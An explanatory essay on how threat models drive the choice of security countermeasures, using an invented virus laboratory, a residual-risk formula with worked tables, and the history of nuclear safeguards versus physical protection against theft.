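# How threat models shape which security countermeasures are adopted

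## What is a threat model, and what does it decide?

A threat model describes what someone wants to protect, who or what might harm it, with what abilities and by which routes, and which harms the model leaves out. Operators of nuclear plants, banks, airports and laboratories work from threat models, whether or not they use the term. People buy, build and test countermeasures to match their threat model. A countermeasure is any measure meant to prevent, detect, delay or limit a harm, such as a device, a rule, an inspection or a way of working.

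The term is most common among software engineers. Kohnfelder and Shostack write in *Publish Your Threat Models!* that their field has practised structured threat modelling for more than 25 years. They explain that the practice is useful because the word "secure" has no fixed meaning. A door lock, for example, may be good enough against a burglar but useless against a landlord with a key. Customers who ask whether a product is secure may each have a different danger in mind. A written threat model shows them which dangers the designers prepared for, so they can judge whether those are the ones they care about.

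### The parts of the model

A complete threat model states what is protected, the source of harm, that source's abilities, the route it would take, the consequence if it succeeds, and what the model excludes. In a laboratory, the thing protected may be a vial of virus, research data or the ability to keep working. The source of harm could be a burglar, a foreign government, a member of staff or a broken sensor. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, from the US standards agency NIST, rates hostile sources by capability, intent and targeting. A broken sensor has no intent, so analysts have to describe it in other terms. Nuclear regulators use an official document, the design basis threat, to describe the abilities of the attackers that a facility's defences must be able to defeat.

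The World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) describes the analysis of targets, perpetrators, tactics and vulnerabilities as critical to selecting the right defences. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, recommends in its *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026) drawing the system, listing what could go wrong with each element, and then describing a response to each threat. The guide's editors have found that the drawing is often the most critical step. If it leaves out the hardware, nobody will list threats to the hardware or ask for money to protect it.

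A threat is anything that could cause harm. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat could exploit, such as a freezer without a lock. Risk combines the likelihood of a harmful event with the severity of its consequences. An accident, such as a dropped vial, is an unintended occurrence that could result in harm (WHO, 2022). Residual risk is the expected harm that remains once the chosen countermeasures are in place.

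Institutions define "threat" differently. At the International Atomic Energy Agency, a threat is a person or group with the motivation, intention and capability to commit a malicious act. IAEA (2022) generally reserves "adversary" for someone who attempts such an act. WHO's 2024 glossary also requires malice. NIST's definition is much wider and includes human error, equipment failure and natural disaster among the sources of threat. Under the narrow definition, a computer that fails by itself is not a threat. Someone may still deal with the failure as a safety matter, perhaps in another department with another budget. IAEA acknowledges that its own safety standards and security guidance developed separately until recently. The wide definition is better for comparing countermeasures, because measures against hostile acts and measures against plain failures compete for the same money.

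WHO accepts that people who assess laboratory security may set likelihood aside and look mainly at consequences. It also warns that the intentions of someone who wants laboratory material are difficult to identify. Setting likelihood aside is reasonable when so little is known about it, but an assessor who looks only at consequences will rank a catastrophic theft above a common, smaller failure, however rare the theft may be.

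### Four threats to one laboratory

A laboratory might store a dangerous virus in a locked freezer and use a computer to run its freezers, the tanks where staff grow cultures, and the fans that keep contaminated air inside the containment rooms.

Suppose the director, who holds the virus lawfully, sends some vials to a weapons programme and records them as destroyed. This is diversion, the sending of something lawfully held to a forbidden user or purpose, and either the holder or an insider can do it. Guards will not help, because they take their orders from the director. The first countermeasure is an inventory checked by an outsider, who compares the number of vials with records of what arrived and what staff used or destroyed. In *Control of Proliferation* (1977), the US Office of Technology Assessment, a former research office of Congress, separated diversion by governments entitled to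 hold nuclear material from theft and attack by outsiders. It also observed that inspection assumes a potentially adverse relationship between inspector and holder. An inventory reveals a loss only after it has happened, and it works less well for a virus than for a metal, because anyone with the right equipment can grow a large stock from an amount too small for anyone to notice it is missing.

Burglars who come for the freezer at night, by contrast, are carrying out an attack, a hostile attempt to steal, damage or disrupt something the attacker has no right to touch. The inventory is of little use until morning, so the laboratory first needs a fence, along with the locks, sensors, guards and response forces that make up the rest of its physical protection. A fence can't keep out a determined group for ever, but it lengthens the time that intruders need to get in or out, which IAEA calls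 access delay. The delay helps only if an alarm has sounded and someone is on the way. A fence also does nothing against attacks over the network, and WHO lists unauthorised digital access to laboratory equipment among its examples of security incidents.

Next, a researcher with a valid pass books the growth tanks and uses them to make a more dangerous strain. Nothing has been stolen and nobody has broken in. This is misuse, the harmful use of a system by someone who is able or allowed to use it. The first countermeasure is to check users, which has to cover both their background and their purpose. The risk assessment template in WHO's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2026) includes a question about whether staff passed a background investigation before they got access to the most dangerous material. To check purpose, WHO wants a committee within the institution to review "high-consequence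 research", its term for work with intended benefits that could also do significant harm. Purpose is harder to check because, as WHO acknowledges, some research clearly belongs in this class but the aims and effects of other work are less obvious.

Finally, suppose that nobody means any harm. After a faulty update, the computer starts to warm the freezers and slow the fans, and staff commands have no effect. This is loss of control, in which a system acts outside the limits set by the people responsible for it and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. A perfect inventory, a high fence and carefully vetted staff would not help. The laboratory needs a shut-off, such as a hand switch that disconnects the computer and returns the equipment to a known safe state. A switch that only cut the power would also stop the fans, and contaminated air could leave the building. A shut-off can also fail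 when staff need it. Nuclear engineers call the emergency shutdown of a reactor a scram, and the IAEA has a separate term for an accident in which an expected disturbance occurs and the scram does not work.

If a laboratory's managers considered only burglars, they would build a good fence and few other defenses. The laboratory would probably still pass its security tests, because the same managers would decide what to test.

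### Insiders and overlapping cases

An insider is a person with authorised access who causes harm or helps others cause it. Insiders can take part in any of the four threats, so they are not a fifth. IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020) attributes their advantage over outsiders to access, authority and knowledge, and one of these may be enough. For example, a manager at headquarters with little physical access to the facility can still issue a counterfeit delivery order. The agency's list of potential insiders includes contractors, emergency crews and government inspectors. It also includes people with no bad intent, such as an employee who lets an attacker into the network by clicking on a malicious link.

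Each of the laboratory's first countermeasures depends on an assumption that an insider can break. The clerk who keeps the inventory can falsify it, or a technician can remove amounts each week that are too small for the count to detect. Insiders have passes to get through the fence and have already cleared the check on users. An engineer can tamper with the shut-off months before anyone needs it. The IAEA describes several of these tactics in nuclear facilities and notes that insiders can choose the most vulnerable target and the best time to act.

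Countermeasures against insiders are therefore different. One is the two-person rule, under which at least two authorised and knowledgeable people must be present so that each can detect unauthorised acts by the other. It fails if the two work together. Another is to ask colleagues to report worrying behaviour. WHO recommends this, but insists on an investigation and a right of reply, because an employee with a grudge could use the reporting system to attack someone innocent.

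The four threats also overlap at the edges. Burglars who steal a vial have carried out an attack. If they later infect someone with the contents, that is misuse, because possession has made them able to use the virus. By then the fence no longer matters, and the useful countermeasures are elsewhere, perhaps in another country. A technician who pockets a vial from the freezer where she works has committed a diversion rather than an attack, because she had a right to handle it, though most newspapers would call it theft. WHO also uses "accident" broadly enough to include thefts and diversions caused by negligence.

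A visible failure can also have several possible causes. In NIST's example, a server could go offline because of an outside attack, a malicious administrator, an administrative error, a hardware fault or a power cut. The same is true of the laboratory's fans. If a hacker takes over the computer and staff cannot stop it, the event is both an attack and a loss of control. The shut-off is useful whatever the cause, while better network security helps only if there is a hacker.

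NIST therefore recommends that analysts work with scenarios, which are events in time order, and look at how several weaknesses could combine. The four names are most useful when analysts apply them to each step of a scenario rather than to the whole.

### Why every model leaves something out

No list of threats is ever complete, and nobody would have the resources to respond to one that was. W3C repeats the statistician's saying that all models are wrong and some are useful, and advises designers to represent the parts of a system that raise the most salient concerns. Everyone who writes a threat model has to exclude something, but they differ in how they do it.

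Nuclear safety analysts use explicit rules to decide which factors to exclude. They call this screening, and the IAEA describes it as a way to eliminate less significant factors early and concentrate on the rest. Analysts typically make very pessimistic assumptions and can drop a factor that does little damage even then. They may also ignore types of event below a set annual probability, or possible origins of an event beyond a set distance. Critics can see these thresholds and dispute them. The thresholds work better for earthquakes than for attacks, though, because the probability of an attack depends partly on what the attacker thinks the defenders have neglected.

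Other threats are excluded because someone else is expected to handle them. Kohnfelder and Shostack mention physical access and attacks by administrators as threats that a product's designers may openly exclude. A software company can sensibly leave burglary out of its model if the customer locks the server room, but nobody deals with burglary if the customer believes the company has done so. W3C tries to prevent such gaps by asking people who write web standards to record threats they cannot fix themselves, including those from other technologies on which a standard depends. The writers may also accept a threat, which means stating that they know about it and that a solution is unknown or unreasonable at their level of the system.

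An exclusion becomes a mistake if the harm matters and nobody else covers it, or if the reason for leaving it out no longer holds and nobody has reviewed it. NIST cautions that any risk assessment is valid only for a limited time, because organisations, technologies and threats change. *Threat modeling in practice*, from the software security group OWASP, lists assumptions that people can check or challenge later among the usual contents of a threat model. If the laboratory's managers had written down "staff can always override the computer", the engineer who installed the update could have challenged that assumption.

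These definitions don't determine what the laboratory should buy. If it can afford only two of the four countermeasures, its managers have to decide which threats to leave uncovered. This becomes a budget problem once someone assigns prices and probabilities. The managers will rely on evidence where they have it, and otherwise on legal duties, habit and whatever alarmed them most recently. Nuclear regulators, banks, airlines and AI companies face the same decision with more at stake. How do they choose which threats to defend against, how much money does that take, and what harm results from the threats they leave uncovered?

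## How does a threat model lead to a choice of countermeasures?

People turn a threat model into countermeasures in four steps. They rule out options that address none of the listed threats, choose how to measure success, decide what to test, and give an organization the responsibility and funding to act. Each step also makes the threat model harder to change.

### From the model to a budget

Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, developers list the threats to a product, then the objectives that would counter them, then the functions the product needs. In the 2022 edition, every function must trace back to at least one objective, and the standard's word for one that does not is "spurious". The reason, according to slides from GSAW (2003), a workshop on satellite ground systems, is that a requirement nobody can trace to a threat or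 a policy is potentially a waste of money.

The rule is sensible, since without it any vendor could make a case for its product. But it also means that laboratory managers who considered only burglars would reject an air filter for the containment rooms' exhaust before anyone compared it with the fence. Nobody would find out what the filter costs or how well it works. If a technician suggested it two years later, she would have no figures to compare with those for the fence.

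A threat model that lists more threats can justify more countermeasures. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* contains three standard sets of security controls, for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact, and gives the working assumptions used to select them. ODNI's *Insider Threat Overlays* (2019), from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, starts with the threat from insiders and applies its controls to every system, including some controls that are otherwise required only at the higher impact levels.

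The chosen threat also suggests how to measure success. Managers concerned about burglars might count the minutes a fence adds to a break-in. AI companies often measure what their models can do. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe company frameworks that set capability thresholds, assign mitigations to each and test whether a model has reached them. They object that capability is only a source of risk, and that such analyses often leave out how attackers behave, whom they target and how the harm would occur.

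Good scores on a poor measure can stop people from looking for a better one. *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) quotes an evaluation of a US defence research project that tried to forecast political crises. The project's targets were 80% accuracy and 70% precision. Its researchers came close with naive models that used little more than past events and a few fixed facts, such as population size. A model that only projects the past forward will miss the start and end of every conflict, which are presumably what a government most wants to predict. The evaluation found that the good scores discouraged any further search.

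Testing also follows the list of threats. Under the Common Criteria, it is inconsistent to list very capable attackers as a threat to a product but require little or no analysis of its vulnerabilities. Satisfied evaluators can then state that the security problem "as defined" is solved. The evaluation does not cover the environment in which the customer runs the product, or any threat left off the list. At the laboratory, ten years of mock burglaries would produce a lot of evidence about the fence and none about the air filter, so a cautious manager would probably prefer the fence.

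Finally, an adversary's action is unlikely to get an inspector or a budget unless some agency is responsible for countering it. Bennett, Murphey and Sherr's *System Design and Evaluation for National Safeguards Systems* drew on a 1975 study of how a country should protect its nuclear material. One of its tables lists what an adversary would have to do, from recruiting a team to delivering a device. It marks where the two US nuclear agencies of the time could set requirements and where they would need arrangements with other agencies. Once an agency is responsible, it hires specialists and signs contracts, and a new threat model may mean giving some of its money to another department.

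Courts can assign a duty too, usually after the damage is done. In *How Much Is Enough?*, Soo Hoo describes a test set out by the American judge Learned Hand in 1947. Under this test, someone is negligent if precautions would have cost less than the probability of the injury multiplied by its severity. The formula makes no exception for injuries that a company left out of its threat model.

Engineers run into the same difficulty when they build things in stages. *Optimizing the Design of Spacecraft Systems using risk as currency* (Cornford, Dunphy and Feather, 2002) describes how projects at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory tended to settle the architecture first, then a design that fitted it, then a way to build the design, and only later how to make the spacecraft robust and how to operate it. Risks that nobody had considered early on piled up until later stages, when repairs cost more,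 took longer and disturbed more of the system. The managers of the virus laboratory could have similar trouble if they built a wall close around the ventilation plant and then found no room for a filter.

### A formula for the harm that remains

A manager who can put numbers on the threats and the countermeasures can calculate the residual risk of any combination:

$$R = \sum_i L_i \prod_{j \in S} (1 - e_{ij})$$

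Here $L_i$ is the expected yearly loss from threat $i$ without any of the countermeasures under consideration, $S$ is the set of countermeasures chosen, and $e_{ij}$ is the share of the loss from threat $i$ that countermeasure $j$ removes. A countermeasure with an $e$ of 0.8 leaves 0.2 of the loss, and a second one just as good leaves 0.2 of that, or 0.04 of the original loss. A countermeasure that makes a threat worse has a negative $e$, so an $e$ of −0.5 multiplies the loss by 1.5. The value of a countermeasure is how much it reduces the residual risk.

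In 1979 the US National Bureau of Standards proposed Annual Loss Expectancy, which multiplies the frequency of each harmful outcome by its cost and adds up the results. Bennett and colleagues had already split the frequency into the number of attempts per year and the chance that an attempt succeeds, and they multiplied both by the consequences to calculate risk. The split is useful because countermeasures affect different terms. Deterrence lowers the number of attempts, guards lower the chance of success, and an evacuation plan lowers the consequences. The formula's multiplication across countermeasures appears in software that Cornford and colleagues built for spacecraft designers, who list what could go wrong and how effective each available test or precaution is against it.

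$L_i$ needs to be defined carefully, because managers who estimate the loss from theft with a new lock already in mind, and then credit the lock with reducing that loss, count the lock's effect twice. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026), which proposes a related formula for AI agents, deals with this by putting whatever makes an attack more likely or more severe only in the numerator, and whatever makes it harder or speeds up recovery only in the denominator.

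### Three countermeasures for one laboratory

In this invented example, a laboratory expects to lose $60,000 a year to theft by outsiders, $30,000 to diversion by staff and $10,000 to accidental release. It is considering a locked perimeter, a two-person rule and an air filter. The perimeter keeps most thieves out, but it makes accidental releases more costly, perhaps because the locked gates delay the emergency crew.

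| | Outsider theft | Staff diversion | Accidental release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Effect of locked perimeter | −80% | none | +50% |
| Effect of two-person rule | −10% | −70% | none |
| Effect of air filter | none | none | −90% |

By itself, the perimeter saves 48 on theft and adds 5 to release, for a net saving of 43. The two-person rule saves 21 on diversion and 6 on theft, for a total of 27. The filter saves 9. If all three cost the same and the managers can afford only one, they should buy the perimeter.

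A second analyst might also expect a total loss of 100 but divide it differently, with 20 for theft, 30 for diversion and 50 for release. A third might model only theft, at the original 60.

| Yearly saving from one countermeasure | Losses of 60, 30 and 10 | Losses of 20, 30 and 50 | Theft only, at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked perimeter | 43 | −9 | 48 |
| Two-person rule | 27 | 23 | 6 |
| Air filter | 9 | 45 | 0 |

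The ranking in the second column is the reverse of the first only because the estimated losses have changed. The fence, the rule and the filter work exactly as well as before. Cornford and colleagues noticed something similar in their software, where users weight each mission requirement. Changing the relative weights could significantly alter which risks stood out.

A useful countermeasure can also appear worthless if the threat model omits the loss it reduces. The filter saves 9 a year on the first set of losses and 45 on the second, but the person who models only theft values it at 0, and would do so however much the filter improved. The same person credits the two-person rule with only 6 of the 27 it saves.

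The perimeter, by contrast, looks better than it is when the threat model covers only theft. On the second set of losses, it reduces the risk from theft by 16 but increases the risk from release by 25, so the laboratory would be better off without it. A manager who modelled only theft, and put it correctly at 20, would record a reduction of 16 and might well ask for a second fence. Even on the first set of losses, where the perimeter is worth buying, this manager would report a residual risk of 12 after building it, when the true figure is 57.

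Some scoring methods make it hard to record harm done by a countermeasure. *strideSEA* (2025), a method for evaluating software security that borrows the spacecraft engineers' table of effects, grades each countermeasure by how far it reduces a risk. The scale starts at 0, for no reduction, so it has no grade for a countermeasure that makes something worse.

What each countermeasure saves on its own can mislead people who intend to buy more than one. Cornford and colleagues therefore calculate a "solo" value for each countermeasure and a "delta" value, which is what it adds to those already selected. On the first set of losses, the two-person rule saves 27 alone but only 22.2 after the perimeter, because there is less theft left to prevent. The filter's value rises from 9 to 13.5 after the perimeter, because the perimeter increases the release losses that the filter can remove. On the second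 set, the perimeter does harm by itself but saves 13.5 if the filter is already running.

Comparing whole packages is therefore safer than working down a ranked list. Three countermeasures give only eight packages to check. A typical spacecraft project had 100 or more possible countermeasures, which gave too many packages to check, so the engineers used a search program that tries small changes and keeps the better results. They did not claim that it always finds the best package.

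### What the formula assumes

Multiplying the effects assumes that countermeasures work independently, so that each removes its usual share of whatever the others leave. Two alarms that each stop 80% of thefts would then leave 4% of the loss. If they stop the same burglars, they leave 20%. If both depend on one power cable, a burglar can disable both by cutting it. Bennett and colleagues called failures like this "common mode", a term they borrowed from reactor engineers. They pointed out that one guard may perform several functions, and the facility loses all of them if something happens to the guard.

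The formula also holds losses fixed while defences change, which leaves out the possibility that thieves who meet a fence may try another target or method. Bennett and colleagues state that the frequency of attempts and the chance of success are not independent, because an adversary prefers a route that looks likely to work. Brown and Cox add that the usual formulas for terrorism risk omit such correlations, which can reverse the rankings those formulas produce.

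Averages also don't distinguish frequent small losses from rare large ones. The loss of 60 from theft could mean ten thefts a year at $6,000 each or one theft a century at $6 million. The laboratory could absorb the first and might close after the second, but $L_i$ is the same for both. Soo Hoo considers this the main drawback of Annual Loss Expectancy. Managers who worry about ruin can list the worst outcomes separately or give them extra weight, though they then have to justify the weight.

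The sum covers only the listed threats. Bennett and colleagues say it is crucial that the set of events be complete, and the theft-only column shows the effect of leaving events out.

### When the losses are guesses

An organisation can count past incidents of common losses such as stolen laptops. For the theft of a virus or an attack on a nuclear plant, there may be few cases or none, so someone has to guess. Putting that guess into a formula can make it look more precise than it is. *Security Friction Quotient for Zero Trust Identity Policy with Empirical Validation* (2025) uses a simple version of the residual-risk formula to compare rules for logging in to computer systems. It gives five kinds of attack fixed weights, such as 0.30 and 0.25, and takes the effectiveness of each rule from public guidance, vendors' reports and expert estimates. It then runs 2,000 simulations for each policy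 and scenario. Running more simulations makes the average steadier but can't correct a wrong weight.

Experts may also be scarce. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which estimates how much AI helps cyberattackers, had enough human experts for only one of its risk models, on ransomware, and used language models to simulate expert panels for the rest.

A guess about what an attacker will do can also be wrong because the attacker may know something the defender doesn't. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give an example with two possible attacks. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one of the attacks to 100,000, or the deaths from both to 200,000. Defending against B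 seems best if the attacker will simply choose the attack more likely to succeed. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, there is a 40% chance of learning that it won't and trying A instead. Defending against B alone would then save an expected 540,000 lives, while defending against both would save 576,000. A defender who chose B alone would have the right probabilities for each attack but would be wrong to treat the attacker's choice as already settled.

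The usual reply to these objections is that people will choose countermeasures with or without estimates. Managers who buy a fence but refuse to estimate the loss from an accidental release are still acting as though they had an estimate. Soo Hoo argues that every decision contains judgments about the key quantities, and that writing them down lets everyone see the assumptions and biases of the people involved. Murray and colleagues make a similar case for AI risk. Numbers help people find the source of a disagreement, and a forecast that damage will rise tenfold is much easier to prove wrong than a forecast of "significant" damage.

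Soo Hoo's model, built on public data, indicated that computer crime justified only the cheapest additional protections. Soo Hoo called this conclusion very weak, because the data were anecdotal and many security experts thought they understated the problem. The model's guesses are explicit, so a reader who disagrees knows which figures to challenge. But explicit guesses don't guarantee a useful argument. Soo Hoo's longer report, also titled *How Much Is Enough?*, describes the first generation of computer risk modellers as caught in endless assessment, disagreement and gridlock.

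One way out is to argue only about numbers that could change the decision. Berinato's article *Calculated Risk* quotes Soo Hoo's complaint that engineers will spend days on whether a variable should be 0.6 or 0.55 when it makes no difference. In the laboratory, if the expected losses from theft and diversion stay at 60 and 30, the perimeter remains the best single purchase until the expected loss from release rises above about 34. The managers' estimate of 10 for release can therefore be too low by a factor of three and they will still choose correctly. On its own, the perimeter does net harm only if the expected loss from release is more than 1.6 times that from theft. Two people who disagree about every figure in the table may still agree on whether the ratio is that high.

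If managers can't agree even on that, they can choose the option with the least bad worst case, as Brown and Cox recommend when several sets of probabilities are plausible. Across the two sets of losses, the perimeter alone leaves a residual risk of up to 109, the filter up to 91 and the two-person rule up to 77. The two-person rule is therefore the safest single purchase if they don't know which set to believe, although it isn't the best option under either set. With money for two countermeasures, they should take the perimeter and the filter, which together leave a residual risk of at most 43.5.

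A colleague can correct a manager's estimate of a threat only if the manager has written one down. The manager who considers only theft has no written figure for accidental release. The colleague could start by adding a column for release, entering 0, and asking the manager to sign the page.

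## Why are nuclear materials guarded differently against states and against thieves?

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The government that lawfully holds such material might divert it to a weapons programme, or thieves might steal it. Separate organisations usually deal with the two threats. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency apply nuclear safeguards, the accounting and inspection meant to detect whether a state has diverted material. National governments arrange physical protection against theft and sabotage.

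*Control of Proliferation* attributes the difference to whether the governments involved share an interest. A country that sells a reactor and the country that buys it both want to keep thieves out, so they can cooperate on guards. If the buyer's own government plans to take the material, the two governments have no common interest, and an outsider has to check. When the Office of Technology Assessment published the study in 1977, the IAEA could not require physical protection or pursue stolen material, and it had no authority to look for secret weapons plants.

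In the United States, "safeguards" had a broader meaning that covered physical protection, control over who could handle and move the material, and accounting. The Office of Technology Assessment explained that all three were aimed at the same adversary, people who were not acting for a state. The US system was not meant to detect diversion by the US government. Accounting therefore had a smaller role at American plants, where it showed after some time whether the guards and handling rules had worked. IAEA inspectors abroad had no guards to rely on, so accounting was their main defence.

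### What an inspector can count

At the end of each accounting period, a plant's operators add up what they started with and what came in, then subtract what went out and what is left:

$$\text{missing} = (\text{opening stock} + \text{receipts}) - (\text{shipments} + \text{closing stock})$$

At a plant where no nuclear material has been taken, the amount unaccounted for should be zero, but it almost never is, because every measurement contains some error and a little material sticks to the pipes.

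A plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a measurement uncertainty of 1% has a standard error of 80 kg in its yearly balance. This normal error is ten times the loss that inspectors most want to find, which is 8 kg. The IAEA calls that amount a "significant quantity" of plutonium, roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb.

Inspectors have to decide how large a discrepancy should raise an alarm. If they accept a 5% chance of accusing an honest plant, they must set the threshold 1.645 standard errors above zero, at about 132 kg. A state that took exactly 132 kg would still escape half the time, since errors are as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. To be 95% sure of an alarm, the inspectors need the loss to be as far above the threshold as the threshold is above zero:

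$$(1.645 + 1.645) \times 80 \approx 263 \text{ kg}$$

That is 33 significant quantities. A state that took only 8 kg would set off the alarm about 6% of the time, compared with 5% for a state that took nothing.

More precise instruments help, but to detect a loss of 8 kg with the same confidence, the plant would have to cut its standard error to about 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of what it handles. The plant could also balance its accounts every month. Each balance would cover only 667 kg, so a 1% uncertainty would be less than 7 kg, and inspectors could reliably detect the loss of 22 kg in a single month. They would have about a one in three chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg in a month. Monthly balances would also produce more false alarms. With twelve tests a year and independent errors, a plant with no missing material would have a 46% chance of at least one.

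Monthly books also do little to reveal a state that removes material slowly. A state that takes 8 kg over a year removes two-thirds of a kilogram a month, a tenth of the monthly standard error. Adding the months together brings back the original problem if a badly calibrated instrument errs in the same direction each time. Even if the errors were independent and partly cancelled out, inspectors could reliably detect only losses of about 76 kg or more over the year.

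These figures apply to plants that handle plutonium in liquids and powders. Inspectors can simply count fuel rods or sealed containers, and a missing container is obvious. They also put seals on containers and cameras in storerooms, so they can rely on an old measurement if nobody has disturbed the material since. Inspectors call this continuity of knowledge. If they lose it, they have to find the material and measure it again.

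### What a guard can stop

Accounting can do its job after the material has gone, because evidence of diversion still gives other governments time to respond. Guards have to act before the thieves leave. Security engineers usually express the effectiveness of physical protection as

$$P_E = P_I \times P_N$$

where $P_I$ is the probability that guards interrupt the attackers before they finish and $P_N$ is the probability that the guards then defeat them. An alarm adds to $P_I$ only if the attackers still need more time than the guards take to arrive.

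Suppose an invented plutonium store has three alarms and a response force that arrives in five minutes.

| Alarm | Chance of detecting the attackers | Time they still need |
|---|---|---|
| Outer fence | 60% | 8 minutes |
| Building door | 80% | 6 minutes |
| Vault | 90% | 3 minutes |

The vault has the best sensor, but its alarm comes too late to stop the theft because the guards would arrive two minutes after the attackers had left. Only the fence and door sensors can detect the attackers in time. If these sensors work independently, the chance that both miss the attackers is 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%, so $P_I$ is 92%. If the guards win 70% of their fights, overall effectiveness is about 64%.

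If the guards take seven minutes instead of five, the door alarm is no longer useful and effectiveness falls to 42%. The managers could hire more guards, buy better weapons, or thicken the vault. Three extra minutes of cutting through steel would make the door alarm useful again and bring effectiveness back to 64%, even if the guards were no faster. *Control of Proliferation* called for serious study of this trade-off, because enough delay would let police or soldiers from outside the site do the fighting. A large permanent guard force was expensive, and some private plants might have closed rather than pay for it.

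The Office of Technology Assessment was wary of using a formula to set the number of guards. Armed robbers seldom begin with an assault. They often use stealth or deception, and may be standing next to the guards before they show a weapon. A robber in a convincing uniform might pass the fence and the door without setting off an alarm, which would reduce $P_I$ to zero however well the guards shoot. The office wanted security and nuclear experts to examine each site together and try to design attacks that would succeed.

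### How guards came later than inspectors

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear activities, but it does not require anyone to guard the material against thieves. Bunn and Steinhausler, in *Guarding Nuclear Reactors and Material From Terrorists and Thieves*, written soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, explain that nuclear terrorism did not seem a significant threat when diplomats drafted the treaty. The omission was reasonable in 1968, but by 2001 they considered it a dangerous gap.

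Concern about theft grew in the 1970s. In the United States, public interest and funding increased after what the Office of Technology Assessment called years of complacency. In 1976, two US nuclear agencies reviewed the private plants that handled weapons-grade material. They asked whether each plant could stop one dishonest employee, or three well-armed outsiders who might have an insider's help. Nearly half the companies could not, and regulators ordered them to improve.

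The IAEA had already published non-binding recommendations on physical protection, which it reissued in 1975 as INFCIRC/225 and has revised several times since. As late as 2001, the agency's inspectors did not check whether countries followed them, according to Bunn and Steinhausler. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, asked its customers to take the recommendations into account but did not require them to.

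The first binding agreement was the 1980 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. It sorts material by quantity and by how easily someone could make a weapon from it. More than 2 kg of plutonium, for example, goes into the top category. When stored in connection with international transport, it must be in a protected area that is watched by guards and open only to people vetted for trustworthiness.

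However, the convention's protection rules applied only to material in international transport. The US draft had also covered material in domestic use, storage and transport, but several governments objected, and their participation mattered. The rules therefore covered plutonium while it was being shipped by sea from England to Japan, but not once it was in use at a Japanese plant.

Experts who met at the IAEA from 1999 found three problems with this arrangement. All the smuggled material known to the agency seemed to have come from domestic use, storage or transport, which the convention did not cover. Experts from developing countries said they had difficulty persuading their legislatures to pass laws or provide money without an international requirement. And the amount of material under IAEA safeguards in peaceful programmes had grown sixfold since negotiators wrote the convention.

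In 2005, governments adopted an amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material that extended it to domestic material and added protection against sabotage. The amendment came into force only in 2016, after enough governments had ratified it. The amended convention requires countries to protect their material but gives the IAEA no right to inspect their security measures.

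### What the thefts showed

In 1997, only 11 of 19 surveyed countries with nuclear facilities reported designing their physical protection to deal with terrorism. Bunn and Steinhausler offer this as evidence that national practice varied widely and was often inadequate. The sample is small, and governments' reports about their own designs can't show whether the 11 would have stopped an attack. But a government has little reason to understate its own security, so the other eight probably did have a gap in their protection against terrorism.

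A survey for Gosatomnadzor, the Russian nuclear regulator, covered thefts between 1990 and 1995 from the facilities it supervised. Every recorded theft involved an insider, often with outside help, and neither the accounting systems nor the protection systems then in place detected any of them. The thefts must have been discovered in some other way, and others may never have been discovered. Because the survey covered only known thefts at one regulator's sites, it can't be used to estimate how common insiders are among nuclear thieves in general.

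One reason, which the effectiveness formula suggests, is that an employee with a pass gets through the fence and the door without setting off an alarm, so the guards don't know to interrupt the theft. Better defences against such an employee are an accurate inventory, radiation detectors at the exits and the two-person rule. IAEA inspectors specialise in inventories, but the 1968 treaty requires safeguards only in countries without nuclear weapons, so it did not require inspectors to count Russia's material. If they had counted it, they would have been looking for theft by the state.

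An inventory would not have caught every insider either. The convention gives its highest protection to amounts of plutonium above 2 kg. At the plant with a standard error of 80 kg, the loss of 2 kg would barely change the yearly balance. A thief who needs only a small sample to impress a buyer could take far less.

### Should the two systems be joined?

Governments have two legitimate reasons to keep foreign inspectors away from their guards. Physical protection involves police, soldiers and the use of deadly force, which few countries will put under outside supervision. Guard plans are also useful to attackers. For example, a thief who learns that the response force takes seven minutes to arrive knows how much time there is to open the vault. Accounting records are sensitive too, but the amount of plutonium in a store is less useful to a thief than the time when the guards change shifts.

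The IAEA's experts accepted both reasons. They wanted to keep the protection of particular facilities confidential and make national governments wholly responsible for guards. They also opposed any international oversight, compulsory reports or review by other countries. US experts wanted some form of verification but lost the argument. Bunn and Steinhausler speculate that nuclear companies feared higher costs, that some European countries could not believe material stolen in the Congo would threaten them, and that China and Russia may have feared inspections.

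The need for secrecy does not justify everything the experts asked for. Inspectors could confirm that a country has a law on physical protection, a regulator and a programme of tests without learning where guards are posted. Bunn and Steinhausler made an even more modest proposal that seems unlikely to help thieves. Countries would send the IAEA their legislation so it could see whether they had adopted standards and inspected their own sites.

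Another argument for closer links is that a government that wants a bomb but cannot divert its own plutonium might buy stolen plutonium. Bunn and Steinhausler argue that inspections and export controls would become futile if enough weapons material reached the black market. An inspector could correctly report that a country had diverted nothing, yet miss the plutonium it had bought from a thief.

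Merging the guard and inspection systems completely would be a mistake. Guards take orders from the government that the inspectors are checking, so the two systems need separate chains of command. They could still share their work on insiders, because a reliable inventory and strict handling rules make nuclear material harder for a dishonest technician to steal and harder for a dishonest government to conceal.

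### After the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Neither system could stop this kind of attack. The main protection against it was legal. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) recalls resolutions by the agency's members declaring that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the UN Charter.

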